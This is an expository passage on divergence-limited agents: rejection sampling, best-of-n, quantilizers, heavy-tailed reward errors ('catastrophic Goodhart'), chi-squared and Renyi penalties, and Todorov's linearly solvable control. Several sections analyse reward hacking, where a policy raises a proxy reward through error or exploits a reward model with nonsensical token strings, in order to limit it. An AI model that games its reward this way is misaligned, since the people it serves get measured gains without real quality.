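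The method's one demanding requirement is that the agent must know U*, or at least a number that no reward exceeds. If the agent sets U* too high, the policy stays the same but sampling takes more draws. In the example, setting U* to 3 raises the expected number of draws from 4.2 to 11.5 at α = 1 and from 15.6 to 313 at α = 3. Setting U* too low changes the policy. With U* set to 1, the agent accepts the fair and good options with equal probability, as if both had a reward of 1. At α = 1 it then needs only 1.8 draws on average, but it takes the good option 9% of the time instead of 21%. This reasonably describes someone who settles for "good enough", but the policy no longer maximises the original free energy.

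These formulas explain the simulation with a million policies, in which Ortega and colleagues ran 300 searches at each setting of α. For large α, the expected number of draws is close to 2α, so search effort rose roughly in proportion to α. At α = 10 the agent needs about 19 draws and gets an average utility of 0.89, and at α = 20 it needs about 39 and gets 0.95. Doubling the search therefore adds 0.06 to the average utility, and doubling it again adds about half as much.

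The proportional rule stops holding once α is large enough that the agent accepts only the best policy. The simulation has just one such policy, so the number of draws levels off at a million, and random search is then no better than checking every policy.

### Why divergence understates the search

As in the ticket model, relative entropy is at most the logarithm of the expected number of draws. For the Boltzmann policy, combining the formulas for both quantities gives the exact difference:

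log (expected draws) = D(π*‖π0) + α (U* − expected reward)

| α | Expected draws | Logarithm of draws | Divergence (nats) | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 1.18 | 0.16 | 0.002 | 0.16 |
| 1 | 4.2 | 1.44 | 0.25 | 1.19 |
| 3 | 15.6 | 2.75 | 2.00 | 0.74 |
| Without limit | 20 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 0 |

The difference is the average choice-specific cost from the ticket model. It approaches zero as α approaches zero, because the agent accepts almost everything, and also as α becomes very large, because the agent takes only the best option.

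Divergence is an especially poor guide to the number of draws when α is small, because it grows with the square of α, while the logarithm of the number of draws grows in proportion to α. At α = 0.1, the agent inspects 18% more options than one that takes the first option it draws, but estimating from the divergence of 0.002 nats would give an increase of only 0.2%.

The expected number of draws equals the largest ratio π*(a)/π0(a), which at α = 1 is 4.2, for the good option. This maximum can be very large for long or detailed options. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that it often grows exponentially with the problem's dimension.

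Importance sampling, which estimates an average under one distribution by weighting samples from another, does take about exp(D) draws. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015) proved in *The sample size required in importance sampling* that a sample of about this size is both necessary and sufficient in fairly general conditions. *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026) applies this result to rare events and explains that averaging the logarithms of the weights reduces the influence of a few huge ones. If a Boltzmann policy has a divergence of 10 nats, about 22,000 draws from the default are enough to estimate its expected reward. Acting on the policy by rejection sampling takes at least that many draws on average, and possibly far more.

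Relative entropy also measures how much information an agent needs to send to communicate its choice. Suppose two people have the same list of random draws from the default distribution, and one wants to tell the other which draw to accept. Sending its position in the list can take more bits than necessary, since the accepted draw may come very late. According to *Data Compression with Stochastic Codes* (2026), rejection sampling isn't designed to keep that position small, but reordering the draws solves the problem. *Rejection Sampling is Optimal for Relative Entropy Coding* (2026) describes one such scheme, which uses at most I + log(I + 1) + 9 bits, where I is the average relative entropy in bits. The nine extra bits make the bound useless when I is small but hardly matter when I is in the thousands.

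An agent may search for a very long time to find a choice that takes only a few bits to describe. *Data Compression with Relative Entropy Coding* (2025) treats message length and running time as separate goals, and gives the average running time of rejection sampling as the largest ratio of target to proposal probability.

Tolerating a small error can greatly shorten the search. The policy that departs from the default 1% of the time, for a one-in-a-million plan, takes about 10,000 draws to sample exactly. An agent that takes its first draw from the default will match that policy's probabilities to within one percentage point. *The Sample Complexity of Approximate Rejection Sampling* (2023) shows that von Neumann's method is essentially optimal for approximate sampling too, so the agent doesn't need a more complicated procedure to benefit.

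### Splitting options more finely

Listing the tunnel's two lanes separately didn't make the commuter's search harder, and Ortega and colleagues show that this holds in general. If an agent divides an option into several versions and gives the original option a utility equal to the certainty-equivalent of those versions, Z doesn't change. The chance of accepting a draw is Z/exp(αU*), so it doesn't change either.

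The result depends on keeping U* the same, which isn't always possible. Suppose the good option is really two equally likely versions with rewards of 1 and 2.49. At α = 1 their certainty-equivalent is 2, so Z is unchanged. But the sampler only works if U* is at least as high as the best reward, which has risen from 2 to 2.49, so the expected number of draws rises from 4.2 to 6.9. Listing more options doesn't in itself lengthen the search, but discovering that some versions are better than others can.

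### Taking the best of n

A simpler method, best-of-n sampling, is to draw n options from the default and take the one with the highest reward. Engineers use it widely to choose among a language model's answers. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* notes that many papers call this "rejection sampling", although it is a different procedure. Best-of-n always stops after n draws, doesn't need U*, and depends only on the ranking of the rewards, not their size. Raising the good option's reward from 2 to 200 would change the Boltzmann policy but not the best-of-n policy.

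For years, papers on language models stated that the divergence of the best-of-n policy from the default was exactly

log n − (n − 1)/n

The formula comes from giving each option a score u, the share of the default's draws that have lower reward. If draws never tie, u is uniform under the default, and the highest u among n draws has density n uⁿ⁻¹. The formula is the average logarithm of that density, log n + (n − 1) × (−1/n).

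*Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) showed that the formula is only an upper bound. Its example is a fair coin with a reward for tails. However large n is, best-of-n can at most produce tails every time, so the divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats. The formula gives 1.40 nats at n = 10 and keeps growing with n.

Drawing the same response more than once causes the discrepancy. Beirami and colleagues prove that the formula overstates the divergence by at most 2n(n − 1)δ if the default gives no response a probability above δ. With n = 100 and no response more likely than one in a hundred million, the error is below 0.0002 nats. The error can be large for short responses, where the same few keep coming up.

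Their proof assumes finitely many options with distinct rewards. In *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, Mroueh (2024) extended the bound to tied rewards and infinite sets of options. Mroueh also found that the formula is exact when each option has its own reward and the distribution of rewards is continuous and strictly increasing.

In the three-option example, best-of-n comes close to the Boltzmann policy but doesn't match it:

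| n | Reward from best-of-n | Actual divergence (nats) | Formula (nats) | Boltzmann reward at the same divergence | Draws for that Boltzmann policy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.62 | 2.7 |
| 4 | 0.95 | 0.46 | 0.64 | 0.99 | 5.9 |
| 16 | 1.56 | 1.58 | 1.84 | 1.60 | 13.2 |

The Boltzmann policy always earns at least as much as best-of-n for the same divergence, because it maximises reward at a given divergence, but it can earn less for the same number of draws. Best-of-n earns 0.95 with four draws, while rejection sampling at α = 1 takes slightly more draws and earns only 0.81, because it sometimes accepts a poor option that happens to come first. With about 16 draws, rejection sampling earns 1.75 and best-of-n earns 1.56. An agent that knows the best possible reward can stop as soon as it finds it, so for the same average number of draws it can keep going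 longer when the good option is slow to appear.

Both procedures can raise the probability of a rare option only so far. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) shows that best-of-n can't multiply any option's default probability by more than n. If the default gives an answer one time in a million, best-of-10,000 will return it at most 1% of the time. For rejection sampling, the maximum multiplier is the expected number of draws.

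Best-of-n and the Boltzmann policy can coincide exactly. Balasundaram and Rameshwar (2026) prove in *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* that, when rewards never tie, this happens only if the default's rewards follow an exponential curve up to a fixed maximum. Ortega and Braun's urn example, in which the reward is the logarithm of the share of balls below the chosen number, meets this condition. With a finite number of options the match is never perfect, but in a discrete version of the urn example the remaining divergence shrinks with the square of the number of options.

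For very long texts, best-of-n and the Boltzmann policy agree more generally, in the sense that the divergence per token between them goes to zero as the text gets longer. *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (2024) showed this for sequences of independent tokens (the word fragments from which language models build text). Balasundaram and Rameshwar extended the result to sequences in which each token depends on a fixed number of earlier ones, as long as the total reward is a sum of local rewards.

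This result is weaker than it sounds, because the total divergence need not go to zero and n has to grow exponentially with the length of the text. Allowing 0.1 nats per token over 100 tokens takes about 22,000 samples. More practically, the earlier work also found that with randomly generated distributions over more than 1,000 options, the divergence between the two policies stayed below 0.01 nats for every n up to 1,000.

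When there are few options, best-of-n can fall clearly short of the best trade-off between reward and divergence. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) gives an example with three options in which this happens until n reaches about 50. It proposes drawing n options as before but choosing among them at random, with probabilities proportional to exp(α × reward). *Q-Probe* (2024) uses the same rule and describes it as an approximation to rejection sampling that takes a fixed amount of time. With this rule, the agent doesn't need to know U*, and the distribution of its choices approaches the Boltzmann policy as n grows. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) still takes the option with the highest reward but draws the number of options from a Poisson distribution, which gives almost the same trade-off as the Boltzmann policy.

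The number of draws the soft version needs depends on the Pearson χ² divergence of the Boltzmann policy from the default. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* proves that after n draws the remaining error is at most log(1 + χ²/n) nats. In the example with poor, fair and good options, χ² is 0.73 at α = 1, so 16 draws bring the error below 0.05 nats. At α = 3, χ² is 11.3, and it takes about 220 draws to guarantee the same error.

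## What a limit on divergence allows and what it excludes

A designer can restrain an agent by penalising divergence from the default at a rate of λ per nat, or by capping it at a budget K. Both methods rule out options that the default never takes. Within the default's support, a large enough reward can justify any departure under the penalty, whereas the budget excludes every policy whose divergence is more than K, however good its results.

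With any positive budget, the agent can choose every option in the default's support at some frequency. With a budget of 1 nat, the commuter can't take the tunnel every morning, which would need 1.609 nats, but she can take it on 86% of mornings. The permitted policies form a convex set, meaning any random mixture of two permitted policies is also permitted. With a budget of 0.223 nats, for example, she can take the tunnel on any share of mornings from none to half.

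If the "solution space" that Ortega and colleagues describe is the set of policies open to the agent, K directly controls its size. But these policies are probability distributions, and every option in the default's support still has positive probability under some of them.

### Converting a budget into a price

In *Planning with Information-Processing Constraints and Model Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes*, Grau-Moya, Leibfried and colleagues (2016) limit an agent's deviation from its default to at most K, then rewrite this limit as a penalty with weight 1/α. Choosing the limit therefore amounts to choosing the trade-off parameter, as Leibfried and Braun (2016) point out in *Bounded Rational Decision-Making in Feedforward Neural Networks*.

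In *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) justify the conversion with strong duality, a result from convex optimisation. It applies because the permitted policies form a convex set, expected reward is linear in the policy, and the default's divergence is strictly below the limit. The best policy within the limit is then a Boltzmann policy, with λ set so that its divergence is exactly K.

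In the example with poor, fair and good options, a budget of 0.25 nats gives the same policy as λ = 1, and a budget of 2 nats the same policy as λ = 1/3. With a budget of 3 nats or more, the agent can take the good option every time, so the limit no longer constrains the policy and λ is zero.

The corresponding λ is also the rate at which expected reward rises, per nat, as the divergence limit is raised. A small increase in α raises expected reward by that increase times the variance of reward under the policy. It raises divergence by α times as much, so the ratio of added reward to added divergence is 1/α, or λ. In the example, allowing an extra 0.01 nats raises expected reward by 0.01 units when the limit is 0.25 nats, but by only 0.003 units when it is 2 nats.

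A fixed limit on divergence and a fixed penalty weight λ have different effects when the problem changes. If the designer doubles every reward, an agent with a fixed limit keeps the same policy, whereas an agent with a fixed λ moves further from its default.

A limit on divergence can apply to the average over many situations, as in Mroueh's version for language models, or to each situation separately. An average limit corresponds to a single λ everywhere and lets the agent diverge more in some situations if it diverges less in others. With 100 equally common situations and an average limit of 2 nats, the agent could diverge by 200 nats in one situation if it matched the default in the other 99. Separate limits prevent this, but then λ varies from one situation to the next.

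### How common a rare event can become

Suppose an event has probability p under the default. The event might be choosing any plan from some dangerous group. To find out how likely a policy within the budget can make it, sort the options into those that belong to the event and those that don't, and compare only the two totals. Ignoring the differences within each group can't increase relative entropy, a fact known as the data-processing inequality. If the policy gives the event probability s, then

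s log(s/p) + (1 − s) log[(1 − s)/(1 − p)] ≤ K

The terms s log s and (1 − s) log(1 − s) add up to at least −log 2, and replacing 1 − p with 1 can only lower the left side. This leaves s log(1/p) − log 2 ≤ K, so

s ≤ (K + log 2) / log(1/p)

For a one-in-a-million event and a budget of 2 nats, the bound is 2.693/13.816 = 0.195. Solving the first inequality exactly gives a maximum of about 0.18. The agent reaches this maximum by scaling the probabilities of all options in the event by one factor and those of all other options by another.

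An event that the default produces one time in a million can therefore happen almost one time in five. Rarity gives little protection because the bound depends only on the logarithm of p, the event's probability under the default. Even a one-in-a-trillion event can reach a probability of 8% under the same limit on divergence.

The agent will raise the event's probability to 18% only if the event is rewarding enough. If all other options have a reward of zero, the Boltzmann policy does this when the event's reward is 12.3 times λ. An accurate reward may be unlikely to be that large, but an error in the reward could easily be.

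A designer could guard against this by limiting divergence to about 0.006 nats, which would keep the probability of the one-in-a-million event below one in a thousand. Under that limit, however, the commuter could increase her tunnel mornings only from 20% to 24%.

### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed the quantilizer, an agent with a stricter limit. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) gives the example of an agent whose task is to win money on the stock market. A pure maximiser might crash the market in the process, because its utility function depends only on the money it wins.

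A quantilizer ranks the options by reward and samples from the top fraction q of the default's probability, keeping the default's proportions within that fraction. With q = 0.01, it picks at random from the best 1% of what the default would do. Its divergence from the default is at most log(1/q), or 4.6 nats here, and it can't make any event more than 1/q times as likely as it is under the default.

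The table compares this ceiling with the highest probability that a divergence budget allows:

| Probability under the default | Maximum with K = 2 nats | Maximum with K = 4.6 nats | Maximum for a quantilizer with q = 0.01 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 1,000 | 39% | 75% | 10% |
| 1 in a million | 18% | 38% | 0.01% |
| 1 in a billion | 11% | 25% | 0.00001% |

The last two columns allow the same divergence, but their maximum probabilities for the one-in-a-million event differ by a factor of almost 4,000, because a relative-entropy budget limits only the average logarithm of π/π0, whereas a quantilizer limits the ratio itself. Best-of-100 sampling has the same ceiling on this ratio as the 1% quantilizer.

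The ceiling also limits the harm from a flawed reward. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, divides an agent's true performance into the stated reward and a hidden part. If the hidden part is never positive, the stated reward may overrate an option but never underrates it. In that case, if the default loses k on average through the hidden part, a quantilizer loses at most k/q on average. With q = 0.01, an average hidden loss of 0.001 under the default becomes at most 0.1.

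This holds even if the designer doesn't know which options are harmful. Taylor also proved that, for a given maximum multiplier, no other policy has a better guarantee.

The guarantee fails if the stated reward can also underrate options without limit. Large hidden benefits may then offset equally large hidden losses in the default, and a quantilizer could keep the losses while dropping the benefits. Carey proves that in this case only exact imitation of the default has any guarantee. If hidden losses have a limit but hidden benefits don't, either imitation or outright maximisation gives the best guarantee. The ceiling also applies to each decision, so it compounds when an agent quantilizes a long series of them one by one.

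Carey tested the idea on three simulated tasks: driving a car up a hill, making a one-legged robot hop, and playing video pinball. The agent in each task received a flawed reward, such as how far the robot leaned forward. The quantilizers had higher true scores than agents that maximised this reward. The quantilizer with q = 0.01 did much better than plain imitation on the hopping task, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two. The theoretical guarantee applied only to pinball, so these results don't closely follow the theory.

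### How much reward a budget can buy

The reward a policy can earn within a divergence budget depends on how much reward varies under the default. For any α, no policy has a free energy above λ log Z, so a policy with divergence at most K has expected reward at most λ log Z + λK.

Suppose the reward is sub-Gaussian with parameter σ. Its tails then fall off at least as fast as those of a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and λ log Z is at most the default's average reward plus ασ²/2. The gain over the default is therefore at most K/α + ασ²/2. This holds for every α, and the bound is tightest at α = √(2K)/σ, which gives

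gain ≤ √(2σ²K)

With σ = 1, a limit of 2 nats allows expected reward to rise by at most 2 units, and a rise of 4 units requires at least 8 nats. Mroueh, who proved this bound for language models, points out that it depends only on the tails of the reward under the default, so a better training algorithm can't exceed it.

The bound is exact when rewards follow a normal distribution, because the Boltzmann policy then just shifts the whole distribution upwards. Otherwise it can be loose. Rewards with a range of 2 are sub-Gaussian with σ = 1, so in the three-option example the bound is 0.71 at 0.25 nats, where the actual gain is 0.46, and 2 at 2 nats, where the actual gain is 1.40.

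Monteiro Paes and colleagues give an exact formula:

gain = λ [D(π\*‖π0) + D(π0‖π\*)]

The Jeffreys divergence is the sum of the relative entropies in both directions. At α = 1 in the example, these are 0.25 and 0.21 nats, which add up to the gain of 0.46.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues also show how to estimate this gain before any training, using only samples from the default. They used the method to plot the best possible trade-off between reward and divergence for two language-model tasks, safety and summarisation. Best-of-n came close to this optimum, while three common training algorithms (PPO, GRPO and DPO) fell well below it. In practice, an agent may gain much less than the limit on divergence allows.

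### Rewards with heavy tails

The square-root bound fails if extremely high rewards are not rare enough. A distribution has a heavy tail if the probability of exceeding a level R falls more slowly than any exponential. Suppose that under the default the measured reward exceeds R with probability 1/R², for every R from 1 upwards. Its average is then 2. Now consider a policy that raises this probability to 1/√R for some large R, keeping the default's proportions above R and below it:

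| R | Default's chance of exceeding R | Policy's chance | Gain in average measured reward | Relative entropy (nats) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 10% | 20 | 0.60 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 100 million | 1% | 200 | 0.13 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in a trillion | 0.1% | 2,000 | 0.02 |

The extra probability adds at least R × 1/√R = √R to the average, so the gain increases without limit as R grows. The divergence is at most (1/√R) × log(R^1.5), which approaches zero because √R grows faster than log R.

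*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that, for any heavy-tailed reward with a finite average, a policy can gain reward while its divergence from the default shrinks to zero. The policy raises the chance that the reward exceeds a threshold R to c/R, which increases the average reward by at least c in the limit of large R. The divergence is at most about (c/R) log(1/p), where p is the default's chance of exceeding R. This bound does not shrink to zero with an exponential tail, because log(1/p) grows in proportion to R, but with a heavy tail it does, for suitably chosen, increasingly large values of R.

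Heavy-tailed rewards also prevent a limit on divergence from being converted into an equivalent penalty. The default's average of exp(α × reward) is infinite for every positive α, so the Boltzmann policy doesn't exist. A language model with a limited context has a finite set of possible texts, so its reward technically can't have a heavy tail. Kwa and colleagues therefore call a reward effectively heavy-tailed if it reaches large enough values and a heavy-tailed distribution describes it well.

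The name "catastrophic Goodhart" refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Suppose the measured reward is the sum of true value and error, and only the error has a heavy tail. If true value is sub-Gaussian with σ = 1, the policy in the last row of the table raises the measured reward by 2,000 but changes average true value by at most 0.2, so almost all of the increase is error.

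Average true value can't fall by more than 0.2 either, so this result is less catastrophic than its name suggests. But the average could fall without limit if harmful outcomes also had a heavy tail.

### When the error is harmless

Kwa and colleagues prove that weakening the penalty raises true value without limit under the Boltzmann policy if true value and error are independent and both have light tails, true value has no upper limit, and measured reward varies continuously.

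They find that the result also depends on the error's tail when an agent samples from the default but keeps only outcomes whose measured reward exceeds a threshold, as a quantilizer does. As the threshold rises, average true value returns to its default level if the tail is heavy enough, and grows without limit if it is light enough. Both results assume independence and some further conditions on the tails. A very selective quantilizer can therefore also get a high measured reward with no real improvement, although its ceiling on probabilities still holds.

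Independence is a strong assumption. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, true value and error are both normally distributed, but the error occurs only when true value is between −1 and 1. The error has a light tail and averages zero at every level of true value. Yet the highest measured rewards come almost entirely from outcomes with ordinary true value and large errors, so stricter selection can't keep raising true value.

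El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a strong form of the law, where too much optimisation is harmful, from a weak form, where it is merely useless. In their analysis too, the tail of the error determines which form occurs. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) drops the independence assumption and finds that optimising a measure can reduce true value even when the error has a light tail, so a designer can't declare a reward safe just by checking the tail of its error.

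### Evidence from language models

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores from two reward models (neural networks that score text), one based on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B-alpha. Both models scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and Starling also scored 16,000 texts from the chat model Llama 7B-chat. The scores mostly looked roughly normal, though Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous.

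Sampling seldom reaches the extreme tail, so they also searched directly for high-scoring token sequences. The best one scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33, but its probability under Llama was about exp(−1340). Producing it 1% of the time would require a divergence of 13.35 nats and raise average reward by only about 0.02. An agent could gain far more reward with the same divergence by favouring good ordinary texts.

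These checks suggest that the two reward models have light-tailed errors, but the search covered only a tiny part of the possible texts. Earlier experiments found that true quality eventually falls as training raises the score from a small reward model. Kwa and colleagues think error and true value are probably not independent in these models, which would explain the fall without heavy tails.

Their theorem shows that bad low-divergence policies exist, but not that training will find them. With an ordinary penalty, they think reward and divergence would more likely both grow, which could still raise true value. They worry more about training methods that cap divergence or adjust λ to hold it near a target. Once the agent reaches that limit, it can raise measured reward further by making its errors more extreme and giving up real quality to keep divergence from rising. They support this with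 a toy model, not a proof.

One remedy is to limit the reward itself, but that can cause new errors. Kwa and colleagues note that a stock-trading agent with clipped rewards would have no reason to account for very large gains or losses.

### Stricter measures of divergence

Another remedy is to use a divergence that penalises large probability ratios more heavily, such as the Pearson χ² divergence, which squares them. In the heavy-tail example, the χ² divergence rises from about 100 in the first row of the table to 10,000 and then a million, while relative entropy falls.

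A χ² budget also limits rare events more tightly than a relative-entropy budget does. The 1% quantilizer has a χ² divergence of at most 99. A policy with that budget can raise the probability of a one-in-a-million event to about 1%, compared with at most 0.01% for the quantilizer and 38% for a policy allowed 4.6 nats of relative entropy.

All three limits restrict a Rényi divergence, a family of measures that *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes as a replacement for relative entropy. Each Rényi divergence has a number called its order. As the order approaches 1, the divergence approaches relative entropy. Order 2 gives log(1 + χ²), and infinite order gives the logarithm of the largest ratio π/π0, the ratio that a quantilizer limits. For any policy, raising the order never makes the divergence smaller.

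Zhang and colleagues prove that a budget of any order above 1 limits the gain in reward if the tail falls off at least as fast as exp(−x^θ) for some positive θ. This covers many heavy tails but not the 1/R² tail. For order 2, the gain is at most √χ² times the standard deviation of reward under the default, which is infinite with a 1/R² tail. The gain can then grow without limit under a fixed χ² budget, though extremely slowly. For this tail, the 1% quantilizer would raise average measured reward from 2 to 20, and no policy with the same ceiling could do better.

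The best policy under χ² can drop some options entirely, as in the three-option example. If the budget is too small for the agent to take only the best options every time, the agent drops every option whose reward r is below some threshold t. It weights each remaining option by its default probability times (r − t), instead of times an exponential in r.

Zhang and colleagues tested this by training a 1.5-billion-parameter language model. They made its reward heavy-tailed by raising scores to the sixth, eighth or tenth power while keeping their signs, then judged the results with a stronger reward model not used in training. Under a relative-entropy penalty, the stronger model's scores rose and then collapsed. Under divergence penalties of order 2 to 10, they usually rose and levelled off. The same pattern appeared when they trained a model to exploit a reward model with nonsensical strings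 of tokens.

These results favour higher orders, but some of the stability may come from a stronger penalty, because the penalty weight was 1 throughout and a higher order penalises the same policy at least as much. The heavy tails in the first experiment were also artificial, and the judge was another reward model, not a person.

Another argument for χ² applies with or without heavy tails. A designer usually checks a reward model on outputs from the default, but the new policy produces different ones. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) shows that the model's average error under the new policy is at most √(1 + χ²) times its root-mean-square error under the default. If the error under the default is 0.1, a policy with a χ² divergence of 99 could have an average error as high as 1. Relative entropy gives no comparable guarantee, since it can stay small while χ² is very large.

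*Correlated Proxies* (2024) applies similar reasoning to a reward that correlates with true value under the default. Let r be the correlation and σ the standard deviation of the measured reward. The part of measured reward unrelated to true value has a standard deviation of σ√(1 − r²), so it can account for at most σ√(1 − r²) × √χ² of any gain, and anything beyond that must be real improvement. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) uses the same factor, σ√(1 − r²), as the penalty weight. With σ = 1, a correlation of 0.8 and a χ² of 1, a measured gain above 0.6 guarantees that true value has risen.

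The experiments in *Correlated Proxies* measured divergence by how often the agent visited each state and took each action there. Penalising χ² divergence often led to higher true reward than penalising relative entropy, and the result depended less on the penalty weight.

Stricter limits restrict rare good ideas as much as rare mistakes. If the default distribution produces a very good plan one time in a million, a 1% quantilizer will choose it at most one time in 10,000. An agent with a relative-entropy budget of 4.6 nats, which equals the quantilizer's divergence from the default, could choose it 38% of the time. Which limit is better depends on how far the designer trusts the reward when it is unusually high.

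*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) argues that correcting the reward is better than limiting divergence, which only reduces the damage a wrong reward can do. One way to correct the reward is to average several reward models. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that if the models' errors average to zero, training on the average of enough models approaches the result of training on the true reward. Averaging can't remove an error that all the models share.

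## Decisions that unfold over many steps

A limit on divergence that looks strict for one decision can allow a large total divergence over many. If an agent diverges from its default by 0.01 nats per step, it diverges by 5 nats over 500 steps.

### Adding up divergence along a trajectory

A trajectory is the sequence of states an agent passes through and the actions it takes. Its probability is a product with two factors per step, the agent's probability of taking the action and the environment's probability of moving to the next state:

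π(a₁|s₁) × p(s₂|s₁,a₁) × π(a₂|s₂) × p(s₃|s₂,a₂) × …

Under the default, π0 replaces π and the environment's factors stay the same. They cancel when we divide one product by the other, and the logarithm turns what remains into a sum. Averaging over the trajectories that the policy produces gives the chain rule:

D(trajectories under π ‖ trajectories under π0) = Σₜ E[D(π(·|sₜ) ‖ π0(·|sₜ))]

The average KL divergence covers only the states the new policy visits, so diverging in a state the agent never reaches doesn't add to it. If the limit is 5 nats in total over 500 steps, the agent can use all 5 on one crucial step and follow its default policy for the other 499.

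Suppose the default goes left or right with equal probability, and the agent goes left 57% of the time. The KL divergence is about 0.01 nats per step, and nobody could detect the difference from a single step. Over 500 steps, however, the agent goes left 285 times on average, and the default would go left at least that often only about one time in a thousand.

The effect on rare events is just as large. With a budget of 0.01 nats for a single decision, the agent can raise the probability of a one-in-a-million event to at most 0.16%. With a budget of 5 nats for the whole trajectory, it can raise the probability of an event that occurs in one in a million default trajectories to at most 41%.

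Discounting can hide this growth. Many agents multiply rewards and penalties by a further factor γ at each later step. *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (Levine, 2018) treats this as a probability of 1 − γ that the process ends at each step. With γ = 0.99, a penalty of 0.01 nats per step has a discounted total of at most 1 nat, however long the agent runs.

### Choosing transitions directly

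Planning is hard because the value of an action depends on every later decision. The standard tool is the Bellman equation, which defines the lowest expected cost from a state as the cost there plus the lowest expected cost from the next state, assuming the best action. The equation minimises over actions, which usually means trying them all.

Todorov removed this search by having the agent set the probabilities π(s'|s) of moving from state s to each next state s', rather than pick an action such as "go left". The default π0(s'|s) is the passive dynamics, usually a random walk. At each step, the agent incurs a state cost q(s) plus the divergence D(π(·|s)‖π0(·|s)). Dvijotham and Todorov (2012) point out in *A Unifying Framework for Linearly Solvable Control* that without the divergence term, the agent would jump to the lowest-cost state.

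Todorov uses costs instead of rewards, in units where α = 1. If v(s) is the lowest expected total cost from state s, the Bellman equation is

v(s) = q(s) + min over π of Σ π(s'|s) [log (π(s'|s)/π0(s'|s)) + v(s')]

He defines the desirability of a state as z(s) = exp(−v(s)), so a state with a low future cost has a high desirability. The bracket then equals log [π(s'|s) / (π0(s'|s) z(s'))]. This would be a relative entropy if the terms π0(s'|s) z(s') added up to one. Dividing them by their total, G(s) = Σ π0(s'|s) z(s'), gives

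v(s) = q(s) − log G(s) + min over π of D(π ‖ π0z/G)

The last term is zero when the two distributions match, as in the one-step derivation of the Boltzmann policy. The best policy is therefore the default reweighted by desirability:

π*(s'|s) = π0(s'|s) z(s') / G(s)

What remains is v(s) = q(s) − log G(s). Taking exponentials gives

z(s) = exp(−q(s)) Σ π0(s'|s) z(s')

This equation is linear in z. Since z is known at goal states, the n other states give n linear equations in n unknowns. To allow for a different penalty weight, *The Terminal Representation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) multiplies v and q by α before taking exponentials.

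In Todorov's coin toss, where only heads has a cost, the desirabilities are exp(−1) = 0.368 for heads and 1 for tails. With a fair coin as the default, G = 0.684 and the best probability of heads is 0.184/0.684, the same 27% as before.

A short corridor shows how the method handles several steps. The goal is at one end, next to a near position, with a far position beyond it. By default, the agent moves from the near position to the goal or the far position with equal probability. From the far position, it either moves to the near one or stays where it is, also with equal probability. Each step away from the goal costs 1. The equations are

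z(near) = 0.368 × [0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × z(far)]

z(far) = 0.368 × [0.5 × z(near) + 0.5 × z(far)]

The solution is z(near) = 0.192 and z(far) = 0.043, which correspond to costs of 1.65 and 3.14. The agent should move towards the goal 96% of the time from the near position and 82% from the far one.

Todorov compares this with policy iteration, a standard method that alternates between solving a linear equation to evaluate a policy and using the result to improve it. His method solves just one such equation, which he counts as half a step of policy iteration. Similar linear equations hold when the number of steps is fixed or when the agent minimises its average cost per step. With discounting, the equation is no longer linear because it contains z raised to the power γ.

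### Values from default trajectories

Substituting the linear equation into itself again and again gives the path-integral form:

z(s) = the default's average of exp(−total state cost from s to the goal)

From the near position in the corridor, the default goes straight to the goal half the time, at a cost of 1. These trajectories contribute 0.5 × 0.368 = 0.184 to the average, and all the longer ones together add 0.008. The agent can therefore estimate the optimal policy's value by simulating only the default.

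Good trajectories may be very rare under the default distribution. By Chatterjee and Diaconis's result, an accurate estimate takes roughly exp(D) simulated trajectories, where D is the divergence in nats. A divergence of 5 nats requires about 150 trajectories, but 50 nats, or 0.1 nats per step over 500 steps, requires about 5 × 10²¹.

Under the optimal policy, each trajectory's probability is its default probability times exp(−total state cost), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1. This is the Boltzmann policy again, with whole trajectories as the options. If the cost of a state is minus the log-likelihood of the observation made there, this distribution is also the Bayesian posterior over the system's trajectories, given the observations. *Reinforcement Learning, Optimal Control, and Bayesian Filtering in Data Assimilation* (2026) uses this result to connect control with estimating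 a system's states from noisy observations.

Linearity also makes solutions reusable. Suppose a designer has calculated the desirability of every location in a building for a robot that must leave by one door, and again for a robot that must leave by another. If the robot may use either door, the desirability of each location is the sum of those two values. At a location where the values are 0.3 and 0.1, the robot should follow the first door's policy with probability 75% and the second door's with probability 25%.

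### Tests on ordinary problems

Todorov first tested the method on finding shortest paths. The default is a random walk on a graph, and every state except the goal has the same cost ρ. An agent that follows a shortest path of k steps incurs a total cost of kρ plus a penalty for always taking the correct turn. If this penalty is less than ρ, dividing v by ρ and rounding down gives k. From the far position in the corridor, where k = 2, v/ρ is 3.14 when ρ = 1, which wrongly rounds down to 3, but increasing ρ to 40 lowers it to 2.03, which rounds down to 2.

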